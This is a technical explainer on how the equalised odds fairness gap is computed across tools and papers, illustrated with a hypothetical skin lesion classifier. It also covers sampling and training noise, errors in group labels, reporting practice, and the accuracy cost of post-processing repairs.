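Equalised odds compares at least four rates, but papers and software usually reduce them to one number, the equalised odds gap. This number has no standard formula. Five formulas in current use give 0.12, 0.08, 0.16, −0.04 and 92 for the same 2,000 predictions from the skin lesion classifier.

### From four rates to one number

Evaluators almost always start by taking the differences between the groups' rates. The lesion classifier has a TPR of 0.90 for group A and 0.78 for group B, and an FPR of 0.10 for group A and 0.14 for group B. Subtracting group A's rates from group B's gives a TPR difference of −0.12 and an FPR difference of +0.04. Some authors use the true negative rate instead of the FPR, which only reverses the sign of the second difference.

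The formulas vary in how they combine the two differences. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, returns the larger absolute difference by default, here 0.12. yardstick's R function *Equalized odds* and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) do the same. Fairlearn's `agg='mean'` option instead averages the two absolute differences, which gives 0.08. Chai and colleagues add them, which gives 0.16.

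The NH-Fair benchmark, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, uses a score where higher is better, unlike a gap. For each class, it finds the share of each group's images that the classifier labels correctly and subtracts the absolute difference between the groups from one. It then averages the results over the classes. The lesion classifier gets 0.88 for malignant images and 0.96 for benign ones, so its score is 0.92, or 92 out of 100. Anyone who mistakes this score for a gap will rank methods in reverse order.

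The "average odds difference" in IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) toolkit keeps the sign of each difference. It subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and averages the two results. With group B as the unprivileged group, this gives (0.04 − 0.12) / 2 = −0.04.

The table applies these formulas to the lesion classifier and to two other hypothetical pairs of differences.

| Formula | TPR −0.12, FPR +0.04 | TPR −0.10, FPR +0.10 | TPR −0.10, FPR −0.10 |
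| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger absolute difference | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Signed average | −0.04 | 0 | −0.10 |
| NH-Fair score (higher is better) | 92 | 90 | 90 |

With two groups and two classes, a reader can convert some of these figures into others. If S is the sum of the absolute differences, the mean is S/2, the NH-Fair score is 100 × (1 − S/2), and the larger difference is between S/2 and S. S alone is not enough to calculate the signed average. For example, Chai and colleagues report a gap of 26.42% for standard training on the CelebA face photographs. Fairlearn's mean option would make this 13.21%, while its default could give anything from 13.21% to 26.42%.

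The abbreviation EOD can refer to different formulas. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, it is the larger of the TPR and FPR differences. In *FairBalance*, Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) use it for the equal opportunity difference, which covers only the TPR. The two measures have the same size for the lesion classifier only because its TPR difference is larger than its FPR difference.

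### Signed differences can cancel

Suppose group A has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, while group B has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. The miss rate and the false alarm rate are both twice as high in group B. Subtracting group A's rates from group B's gives −0.10 for TPR and +0.10 for FPR, so AIF360's average of the two differences is 0.

As Yu and colleagues explain, a signed average of 0 means only that the TPR and FPR add up to the same total in both groups, in this case 1.00. They call this a relaxed version of equalised odds. With two groups, it establishes the full criterion only if the TPR difference is also 0. In AIF360's documentation, 0 "indicates equality of odds", and IBM's *Average odds difference metric* describes it as "Both groups have equal odds", but neither description is correct here.

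If the classifier is worse at telling malignant from benign lesions in one group, for instance because it learned from few photographs of darker skin, the two differences have opposite signs. They then cancel in the signed average, which can miss the problem entirely. If the classifier flags one group more readily, whether or not the lesions are malignant, the differences have the same sign and the signed average shows the gap.

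The signed average does have a use, though. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes radiology benchmarks in which the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is often similar for Black and white patients, but at a shared threshold the models have a lower TPR for Black patients and a higher FPR for white patients. The signed average would show this disparity because both rates are lower for Black patients.

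Fairlearn's developers discovered the cancelling when a contributor offered to add an average odds difference to the library. In the online discussion, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, one developer noticed that AIF360 lets positive and negative differences cancel, whereas the proposed code took absolute values first. Another was "very surprised" by AIF360's choice, because the point of separating the two rates is to see what overall accuracy hides. They decided against a new function with a confusingly similar name and added the `agg` option to the existing one, keeping the larger difference as the default.

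One objection in that discussion, that good performance on one rate can make up for poor performance on the other, also applies to absolute averages. The developer who raised it therefore generally advises computing the two error rates as separate metrics. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* (2025) keeps differences from cancelling out but doesn't solve this problem. TPR and FPR differences of 0.16 and 0 have the same mean as differences of 0.08 and 0.08, though the first classifier may be far more dangerous for cancer patients. The R function *eval_eq_odds* takes the more cautious approach of reporting the false negative rate and the FPR separately for each group.

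### More than two groups

Suppose the lesion test set gains a group C of 1,000 photographs, 300 of them malignant, on which the classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. The evaluator now has three pairs of groups to compare.

By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, for TPR and FPR separately, and reports the larger difference. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) uses the same maximum-minus-minimum rule to extend a two-group measure to three racial groups in glaucoma images. For the lesions, the largest TPR difference is 0.12, between groups A and B, and the largest FPR difference is 0.10, between groups A and C, so the gap is 0.12. Fairlearn's mean option averages the two differences to give 0.11, which is more than the mean difference for any one pair of groups because the two differences come from different pairs.

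Fairlearn's `to_overall` option compares each group's rates with those of the whole test set and returns the largest difference. The overall TPR is 0.846 and the overall FPR is 0.151, so the gap is 0.07, the difference between group B's TPR and the overall TPR. The result depends on group sizes, because a large group pulls the overall rate towards its own. The option changes the gap even with only two groups, giving 0.09 instead of 0.12 for the original classifier.

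An evaluator could also average the differences over all pairs of groups, which gives 0.08 for the TPR and 0.07 for the FPR. However, an average can hide one badly served group. If nine groups had the same TPR and a tenth had a TPR 0.12 lower, only 9 of the 45 pairs would differ, so the average difference would be 0.024, while the largest would be 0.12. The largest difference is therefore better for detecting such a group, although it can never fall as an evaluator adds groups, and chance variation tends to increase it.

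Yu and colleagues extend the signed average by adding the TPR and FPR within each group, subtracting the lowest total from the highest, and halving the difference. The result is never negative, but differences in TPR and FPR can still cancel each other because the method adds the rates before comparing groups.

Papers in the same field can use the same label for different formulas. *FYC* (2026), a paper on detecting faked images of faces, adds the largest TPR difference to the largest FPR difference and equates the result with a measure called FEO in an existing benchmark. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) also reports FEO, but defines it as the sum of every group's distances from the mean TPR and mean FPR. The formulas agree when there are two groups, and both give 0.16 for the original lesion classifier. If an evaluator split groups A and B into two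 halves each, with unchanged rates, the same classifier would still get 0.16 under the *FYC* formula but 0.32 under the other.

With several protected attributes, the gap also depends on how they are combined. Both Yu and colleagues and Grazioso and colleagues form groups from combinations of the attributes' values. Kurian and colleagues measure the gap separately for age, race and sex and average the three results. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) uses the largest difference across attributes.

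Measuring the gap for one attribute at a time can miss gaps between combinations of attributes. Suppose the TPR is 0.90 for women with lighter skin and men with darker skin, and 0.70 for men with lighter skin and women with darker skin. If the four groups have the same number of cancers, the TPR is 0.80 for each sex and for each skin type. The TPR gap is then 0 for both attributes, but 0.20 across the four groups.

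### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the full definition covers every cell of the confusion matrix. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) implements this by comparing each group's rate with the overall rate for every combination of true and predicted class. With two groups and K classes, this produces 4K² inequalities, or 196 for seven classes.

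NH-Fair compares only the rates of correct classification for each class. With two classes this loses no information, but with more it ignores which wrong class the model predicted. This affects NH-Fair's one seven-class task, in which models classify photographs of faces by race.

A three-class lesion model shows how much the diagonal can miss. The table gives the share of each true class that receives each label.

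| True class | Group | Called melanoma | Called carcinoma | Called harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma | A | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Melanoma | B | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Carcinoma | A | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Carcinoma | B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Harmless | B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The model is right equally often in both groups for every class, so its NH-Fair score is a perfect 100. Yet it classifies 18% of melanomas as harmless in group B and only 2% in group A. The largest difference between matching cells is 0.16, so the model violates equalised odds. If the clinic merged the two cancers into one class, with equally many cases of each, the TPR would be 0.965 in group A and 0.835 in group B, and the ordinary two-class gap would be 0.13.

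The gaps in all the cells still have to be combined into one number. The largest gap here is 0.16, but the average over all nine cells is 0.06 because five of them have no gap. Averaging usually makes the gap look smaller as the number of classes grows, since many kinds of confusion are rare in every group.

Chai and colleagues use a different formula depending on the number of classes. They add the differences when there are two classes, but when there are more, they take the largest difference and consider only the diagonal of the confusion matrix. Their gaps for CelebA and for a three-class dataset on drug use are therefore not on the same scale.

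### Differences and ratios

A difference and a ratio can give opposite impressions of the same rates. If the FPR is 0.01 in one group and 0.03 in another, the difference is only 0.02, but people in the second group are three times as likely to get a false alarm. The difference measures the extra false alarms, here 20 per 1,000 harmless lesions, while the ratio measures how unevenly the groups are affected, which is easy to overlook when both rates are low.

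Fairlearn has a ratio version that divides the lowest rate by the highest, separately for the TPR and the FPR, and returns the smaller result. A value of 1 means parity. For the lesion classifier, the ratios are 0.78/0.90 = 0.87 and 0.10/0.14 = 0.71, so the function returns 0.71. Kurian and colleagues subtract the average of the two ratios from 1, so lower is better, and the lesion classifier scores 0.21.

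Ratios also depend on which class is called positive. Making "benign" the positive class does not change the absolute differences and only flips the sign of AIF360's average. But the ratio formulas would then compare the original false negative rates, 0.10 and 0.22. Fairlearn's ratio would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, and the figure from Kurian and colleagues would rise from 0.21 to 0.29, even though no prediction changes.

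Kurian and colleagues report a second measure, which averages the ratios of the TPRs and of the true negative rates. For glaucoma images, a model with standard training is 0.261 away from parity between the sexes on their first measure but only 0.088 away on the second. Both measures use ratios of the same model's rates. They differ mainly in that the first includes the FPR, where a modest difference can make a large ratio.

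A ratio of TPRs has the opposite weakness. TPRs of 0.97 and 0.91 have a ratio of 0.94, which looks close to parity, but the classifier misses cancers three times as often in the second group.

Ratios become uninformative when a rate is zero. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* includes an example with 18 cases and three groups, where the ratio is 0.0 and the difference is 1.0, the worst possible values. Three cases determine both results. One group has a single truly negative case, which the classifier gets right, and another has only two, which it gets wrong.

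The same guide warns against treating a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness. That cut-off comes from a rule of thumb in American employment law that compares how often employers select people from different groups, and it has no special meaning for error rates on medical images.

### The gap depends on the threshold

Because equalised odds depends on the threshold, a scoring model has no single gap. Suppose that the lesion classifier's usual threshold is 0.5, and that its scores give these rates at two other thresholds:

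| Threshold | TPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, A | FPR, B | Larger difference | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Moving the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts Fairlearn's default gap from 0.20 to 0.04 without retraining. It also raises false alarms from 47 to 349.

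Researchers choose thresholds in several ways. The function *eval_eq_odds* uses 0.5 by default. Kurian and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) on validation data, which are images kept out of both training and testing. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* chooses the threshold at which the TPR and the true negative rate are roughly equal on validation data. *FYC* corrects the threshold separately for each group. Of the three thresholds in the table, maximising Youden's J would select 0.5, while minimising the gap would select 0.3.

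*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* reports results at a common threshold of 0.5, with no selection on the test data. It then reports a separate analysis that picks the model settings and threshold with the smallest test gap, subject to a limit on lost performance. The second analysis shows what a method can attain, but it is a poor guide to what a hospital should expect, because the hospital would have to pick its threshold before seeing the new patients' diagnoses.

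Some gap measures use no threshold. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which deals with models that label individual pixels, replaces the TPR and FPR with the average predicted probability for truly positive and truly negative pixels. It adds the differences between the groups and uses the sum as a penalty during training. Averages suit training because they change smoothly, but they measure Kleinberg and colleagues' "balance" conditions, which are weaker than equalised odds.

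For example, every malignant lesion in group A might score 0.6, while half of those in group B score 0.9 and half score 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the TPR part of the penalty is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier detects every malignant lesion in group A and only half of those in group B.

### What to state with a gap

Reproducing a gap requires five pieces of information. The first is the formula, including whether it keeps signs, how it combines groups and classes, and whether higher or lower is better. A function name alone is not enough, because options such as `agg` and `to_overall` change the result. The groups also need exact definitions, because "age" could mean two bands or five, and "race and sex" could mean crossed groups or two separate comparisons.

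The evaluator should state which class is positive, because this affects signed averages, ratios and equal opportunity. They should also give the threshold, the reason for choosing it, and whether every group shares it. They should specify which images they used to train the model, choose the threshold and calculate the gap. If they tested several models or several portions of the data, they should also give the order of the calculation, because it can change the result. For example, if the TPR differences in two runs are +0.05 and −0.05, averaging their absolute values gives a gap of 0.05, but averaging each group's rates across the runs first gives a gap of zero.

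For the lesion classifier, a sufficient statement would be: "The larger of the absolute TPR and FPR differences between patients with lighter and darker skin is 0.12 on 2,000 test images, with malignant as the positive class and a common threshold of 0.5, fixed before testing." One more line can give each group's TPR and FPR, with the number of malignant and benign images used to calculate them. Readers can then calculate the gap with whichever two-class formula they prefer and see that the classifier's larger problem is missed cancers in group B.

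## How far sampling and training noise move the gap

The lesion classifier's gap of 0.12 comes from 2,000 photographs and a single trained model. Using other photographs of similar patients or training the model again would have given a different gap. Most gap formulas take absolute values or pick out the largest difference, so chance errors appear as unfairness and make the reported gap too large on average.

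### Why a fair classifier still shows a gap

Suppose a classifier's true TPR, the rate it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar images, is 0.80 in both groups. The test set has 500 positive images from group A and 200 from group B. A rate measured on n images has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(0.80 × 0.20 / n), which is 1.8 percentage points for group A and 2.8 for group B. The squares of the two errors add, so the standard error of the difference is:

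√(0.16/500 + 0.16/200) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

Over many test sets, the signed difference averages zero because group B comes out ahead about as often as behind. The absolute difference is positive in both cases. If the errors are normally distributed, it averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. The expected gap is therefore 2.7 points, although the true gap is zero.

By default, Fairlearn reports the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, so the FPR difference adds a second source of noise. If the true FPR is 0.12 in both groups and the test set has 500 benign images in one group and 800 in the other, the expected gap rises to 3.1 points.

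The inflation shrinks as the true gap grows. With the same standard error, a true TPR gap of 2 points gives a measured gap of 3.1 on average, a true gap of 5 gives 5.2, and a true gap of 10 is almost unaffected. The inflation is therefore worst for classifiers that are nearly fair, including those that a fairness method has just corrected. If a method removed the whole gap, the measured gap would still be two or three points.

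Sampling noise produces a larger gap when more groups are compared, because the highest and lowest of many noisy rates lie further apart. If every group has 200 positive images and a true TPR of 0.80, the expected spread between the highest and lowest measured TPR is about 3.2 percentage points for two groups, 7.6 for seven and 9.2 for twelve. An evaluator who compared two sexes and then seven racial groups could conclude that the model was much less fair by race than by sex, even if it was perfectly fair by both.

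### The smallest cell sets the precision

Each rate in the gap is computed only from the images with one label in one group. The smallest of these cells contributes most of the sampling error, so a gap can be imprecise even when the test set is large.

Researchers often train a classifier to recognise blond hair in the CelebA face photographs, for example, and compare its results for women and men. *ExMap* (2024) lists 19,962 test images: 9,767 of non-blond women, 7,535 of non-blond men, 2,480 of blond women and 180 of blond men. *HSFM* (2026) also counts 180 blond men in the test set, and 182 in the validation set. The TPR for men, which the equalised odds gap depends on, is therefore measured on 0.9% of the test images.

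If the true TPR were 0.80 for both sexes, the standard error of the difference would be 3.1 percentage points. Adding another 180 blond men would reduce it to 2.3, but adding any number of blond women would not reduce it below 3.0.

In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), standard training gives 45% accuracy on images of blond men. This figure is based on 180 images, so its 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of samples) runs from 38% to 52%. Classifying nine more images correctly would raise the accuracy by five percentage points.

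Some groups are too small to test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for demographic parity. If a classifier labels 90% of people negative, a group needs at least 35 members, all labelled negative, before a test at the 5% level can detect that it is worse off. With 35 members, an all-negative result would occur by chance 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 35). The same arithmetic applies to the TPR, counting only positive cases. If a classifier catches 90% of cancers overall, catching all 20 cancers in a group isn't enough to show that it serves that group better.

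### Correcting the upward bias

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising how a rate varies across many groups: the highest rate minus the lowest, the highest divided by the lowest, the largest distance from the average, the mean distance from the average, the variance, and the generalised entropy index, a measure of inequality that AIF360 uses. They proved that the two distance measures and the variance are too high on average. When they simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overestimated the true disparity.

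For the variance, they could say exactly by how much:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

An evaluator can therefore estimate the last term and subtract it. The lesion classifier's three groups have TPRs of 0.90, 0.78 and 0.80 on 500, 200 and 300 malignant images, so the measured variance is 0.0041 and the correction is 0.0005. Subtracting the correction lowers the standard deviation between groups from 6.4 to 6.0 percentage points, so most of the variation is probably real.

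A confidence interval is harder to get. The usual tool is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test data with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. But the measured rates already differ by chance. The bootstrap treats those differences as real and adds a second round of noise, which roughly doubles the variance of each rate around its true value. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups and checked how often a nominal 95% interval for the variance contained the truth:

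| True rates | People per group | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.80 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 0.80 | 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 0.10 to 0.90 | 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 0.10 to 0.90 | 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The last column shows their "double-corrected" estimator, which subtracts the noise added by both the original sampling and the resampling in each bootstrap sample. The amount subtracted is 2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n², averaged over the groups, where Y* is a group's rate and n is its size. A hundred small groups is a severe test, and a plain bootstrap distorts the result much less when there are two large groups that clearly differ.

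They also tested the method on the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 American census, with a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals suggested that the TPR certainly varied between five racial groups and between eight age groups. After the double correction, both intervals included zero, so it is unclear whether the TPRs differ. The oldest group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and its TPR is calculated from only the high earners among them.

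A practical drawback of the correction is that it applies to a variance, while most papers report a difference. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead uses the confidence interval around each subgroup's gap to define a "significant excess", and averages this over the subgroups. One version covers equal opportunity.

### Training the same model again

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the model's initial weights and the order of the training images. Changing the seed produces a slightly different model with about the same accuracy, but the gap can change considerably.

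Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same gap. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained image classifiers with 27 techniques, repeating each 16 times with the same data, seed and settings. The runs differed only because of the software, for instance in how it rounded numbers and divided work between processors. For one fairness method on CelebA, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. The two equalised odds measures, one for true positives and one for false positives, each varied by 7.2 points.

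These are the extremes of 16 runs, so they differ more than a typical pair would. The standard deviation of both equalised odds measures was 2.1 points, which implies that two runs would differ by about 2.4 points on average. That is still enough to mislead, since in 14 of 154 comparisons a fairness method was worse than standard training on average but looked better in at least one pair of single runs. Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning, of which 11 used several identical runs.

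Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the cause of this variation. For one task, detecting smiles in CelebA with perceived gender as the protected attribute, they trained 50 models with the same data order and different initial weights, and 50 with the same initial weights and different data orders. They then tracked each model's gap over the later passes through the data. The gaps rose and fell together when the models shared a data order (average correlation 0.92) but not when they shared initial weights (0.01), so data order caused nearly all the variation.

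This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, where gaps varied even though the data order was fixed. The results probably differ because Ganesh and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a frozen image model, so rounding errors had less chance to grow.

They also found that predictions were least stable for the groups with the fewest training examples. In income data, the share of high-earning women whose prediction changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group. The error rate measured for a small cell is therefore noisy both because the cell has few test images and because its predictions are unstable.

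Training a model many times takes a lot of compute, so Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring the gap at several late checkpoints of a single run instead. They found that the gap had almost the same distribution over the last 200 passes through the training data in one run as it did across 200 separate runs. Their evidence comes from small networks whose accuracy had already levelled off. In a large image model whose training slows to a halt, the gap would probably vary too little at the end, so developers would need to check this method against a few full runs first. Because the gap varies between checkpoints, it is also easy to pick one where it is unusually small.

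Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition model with six seeds. For the worst-served ethnic group, the error rate spanned 4.68 points across seeds, 2.7 times the width of the bootstrap interval from one run. In a separate comparison of accents, enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but hardly changed the spread across seeds. Ordinary validation did not reveal this variation, because the six models' error rates on familiar speech differed by only 0.04 points. The effect was much weaker with more, and more varied, training data.

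By contrast, *FairReL* (2026), a method for detecting faked videos of faces, has standard deviations of at most 0.6 points on its fairness measures over three seeds. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, assuming the results are normally distributed.

Ginjala and colleagues give a rule of thumb for seed noise. If two methods have the same standard deviation σ across seeds, a difference between single runs must exceed 2.77σ to be distinguishable from that noise. The table applies this rule to image classifiers. Its first four rows come from *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, which reports five runs per method. HAM10000 is a collection of skin lesion images, and the GapReg method penalises group differences during training.

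| Image task and method | Standard deviation (points) | Difference needed (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, standard training | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| CelebA, GapReg | 5.76 | 16.0 |
| HAM10000, standard training, ResNet-18 | 3.10 | 8.6 |
| HAM10000, standard training, ResNet-50 | 6.83 | 18.9 |
| CelebA, fairness penalty (Qian and colleagues) | 2.1 | 5.8 |

The standard deviation varies by a factor of ten within one dataset, so developers need to estimate it for their own method and data. The fairness method is also far less stable than standard training here.

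Noise can also enter after training. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a fixed language model in two numerical formats on an employment task. The lower-precision version had an equalised odds gap of 0.0394 instead of 0.0515, so it passed an audit with a limit of 0.05. But all their paired intervals for the change included zero, so it wasn't evidence that lower precision is fairer. Image classifiers may behave differently, but it makes sense to audit a model in the format it will run in.

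### Errors in the group labels

The measured gap also depends on assigning people to the right groups. Paid annotators labelled CelebA, so the sex recorded for each face is an annotator's judgement of a photograph. Skin type labels are often judgements too.

Random mistakes in recording patients' groups usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of the patients in each lesion group are recorded in the other group, whatever the classifier predicted. Recorded group B then has 230 cancers, 50 of them from group A. The measured TPRs become 0.895 and 0.806, so the measured gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.

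If the mistakes in the group labels are related to the classifier's errors, the gap can grow instead. Suppose poor lighting causes half of the classifier's 50 misses in group A and also makes those patients' skin look darker, so an annotator records them in group B. The classifier's predictions are unchanged, as in the earlier example, but the measured TPRs become 450/475 = 0.947 and 156/225 = 0.693, and the gap more than doubles to 25 points.

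Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derived a general formula for this error. They had health records in mind, where analysts often estimate a patient's race from surname and address. For a group's false negative rate (FNR), the measured rate exceeds the true one by:

[(1 − FNR_m) × FNR × ε − FNR_m × (1 − FNR) × ε′] / q

Here FNR_m is the group's measured rate, FNR is the rate across all patients, and q is the group's true share of positive cases. The two unknowns are ε, the amount by which the labels overstate the group's share of missed cases, and ε′, the same for detected cases. For group B in the lighting example, ε is 25/94 and ε′ is zero. The formula then gives an excess of 8.7 points, which matches the counts.

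An evaluator usually doesn't know ε and ε′, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis. The evaluator chooses a plausible range for each, recalculates the rate at the ends of those ranges, and bootstraps the results to include sampling error. For images, a second annotator or a sample of patients' own descriptions could supply the ranges. A larger test set would not help, because it would contain the same kinds of mistakes.

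### A procedure for reporting the uncertainty

The first things to report are the number of images in every combination of label and group, and an interval for each rate. The Wilson score interval is a good choice, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing models by subgroup, uses it for sensitivity and similar rates. If a classifier catches 20 out of 20 cancers, the simplest textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.84 to 1. For the lesion classifier, the Wilson intervals for TPR are 0.87 to 0.92 in group A and 0.72 to 0.83 in group B. Those for FPR are 0.08 to 0.13 in group A and 0.12 to 0.17 in group B.

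The next step is to calculate an interval for each signed difference, before taking absolute values. The standard error of the lesion TPR difference is 3.2 points, so the 95% interval for group B's shortfall is 5.7 to 18.3 points. For the FPR, which is higher in group B, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.4 to 7.6 points. The normal formula is adequate here because every count is large. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian interval when any of the four counts in a comparison is below 30, and they prove that their large-sample result extends to other fairness measures.

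The equalised odds gap is the larger of the two differences, so a cautious evaluator can widen each interval to 97.5%, which makes both contain their true values at least 95% of the time. The TPR shortfall then lies between 4.8 and 19.2 points and the FPR difference is at most 8.1 points, so the gap lies in the same range as the TPR shortfall. With many groups, these intervals become very wide, and the double-corrected variance is a better summary.

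The next step is to train with several seeds and report the standard deviation of the gap. It is better to average each group's rates over the seeds before calculating the gap, since averaging absolute gaps keeps the upward bias. Extra seeds do not reduce the sampling error from the test images. If the seed standard deviation for the lesion classifier were 2.1 points, five runs instead of one would reduce the combined standard error only from about 3.8 points to 3.3, because all the runs are tested on the same 200 cancers from group B.

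To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d between two methods, a study needs roughly 15.7σ²/d² seeds per method. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes 2 seeds per method if σ is 0.58, but 18 if σ is 2.1. Such numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude when σ is estimated from a few runs, as Ginjala and colleagues warn about their own figures.

When two methods share a test set, a paired test removes much of the sampling noise, because images that both methods classify the same way cancel out. Suppose a new method catches 168 of group B's 200 cancers instead of 156, gaining 20 that the old method missed and losing 8 that it caught. In group A, the new method gains 6 cancers and loses 6. The TPR gap falls from 12 points to 6. Treating the two results as independent would give this 6-point improvement a margin of error of 8.5 points, so it could be due to chance. The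 paired calculation uses only the 40 cancers on which the methods disagree and gives an interval of 0.7 to 11.3 points, which excludes zero.

A paired bootstrap does the same for more complicated formulas. It resamples images within each combination of label and group and keeps both methods' predictions for each image together. Both approaches compare only two particular trained models. A claim that one method is better than another also requires several seeds for each method and a test across the runs, such as the Mann-Whitney test that Qian and colleagues used.

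## Reducing the gap and what it costs in accuracy

Once an evaluator has established that a gap is real, the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Hardt and colleagues published a method for correcting the gap alongside their definition in 2016. On the lesion classifier, it removes the gap and lowers accuracy from 0.872 to 0.832. Other methods change the training instead, and some may lose less accuracy. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss is avoidable.

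### The 2016 repair

The repair is a form of post-processing, which changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it. It uses two probabilities for each group. One, p₁, is the chance that a "malignant" output stays "malignant". The other, p₀, is the chance that a "benign" output becomes "malignant". The group's new rates are:

new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

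As p₁ and p₀ vary from 0 to 1, the error rates that the repair can reach in that group fill a parallelogram on a plot of TPR against FPR. Two of its corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1), where every lesion gets the same label. The other two are the classifier's own point and the point given by reversing all its outputs. These are (0.10, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.10) for group A, and (0.14, 0.78) and (0.86, 0.22) for group B.

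Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie in both parallelograms. Group B's parallelogram lies entirely inside group A's, so any point in it will do. The best one minimises the total cost of errors over the 1,300 benign and 700 malignant lesions:

cost of a false alarm × 1,300 × FPR + cost of a miss × 700 × (1 − TPR)

This is a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The constraints here are that the groups have the same TPR and FPR and that all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Standard software solves such problems almost instantly, and a best solution always lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow.

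If all errors cost the same, the best corner is group B's current point. Group B's outputs then stay as they are, and group A has to move to the same point:

0.90p₁ + 0.10p₀ = 0.78

0.10p₁ + 0.90p₀ = 0.14

The solution is p₁ = 0.86 and p₀ = 0.06. Group A keeps 86% of its "malignant" outputs, chosen at random, and 6% of its "benign" outputs become "malignant". On average, the classifier now detects 390 of group A's 500 cancers (387 of the 450 it detected before and 3 of the 50 it missed). Missed cancers rise from 50 to 110, and false alarms from 50 to 70. The gap is now zero, but group A's accuracy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.82. The change helps no one in group B, whose accuracy is still 0.844.

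Smaller reductions in the gap lose less accuracy. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) extends the linear programme so that a developer can choose the largest allowed gap. The table shows the best results for the lesion classifier. Group B stays at a TPR of 0.78 and an FPR of 0.14 throughout.

| Requirement | TPR, A | FPR, A | Accuracy, A | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
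| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| TPR and FPR differences of at most 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.092 | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.78 | 0.087 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Equalised odds | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.820 | 0.832 |

Allowing a gap of five points reduces the accuracy loss from 4.0 points to 1.6. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 2.7 points rather than 4.0, because it requires removing some of group A's "malignant" outputs but not adding false alarms.

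The best solution also depends on how the errors are weighted. Suppose a missed melanoma counts as nine times worse than a false alarm. Group B's current point then has a weighted error of 9 × 154 + 182 = 1,568, while labelling every lesion malignant gives only 1,300. The linear programme would return this useless classifier, which satisfies equalised odds perfectly.

### Working from the score

The useless solution arises because the repair uses only the model's yes-or-no outputs. The model's score gives it more options. A group's reachable region is then everything between its ROC curve and the diagonal, and randomising between two thresholds fills in any dents in the curve. The best classifier that satisfies equalised odds lies on the upper edge of the overlap between the groups' regions, which follows the lowest of their curves, as in the lending example.

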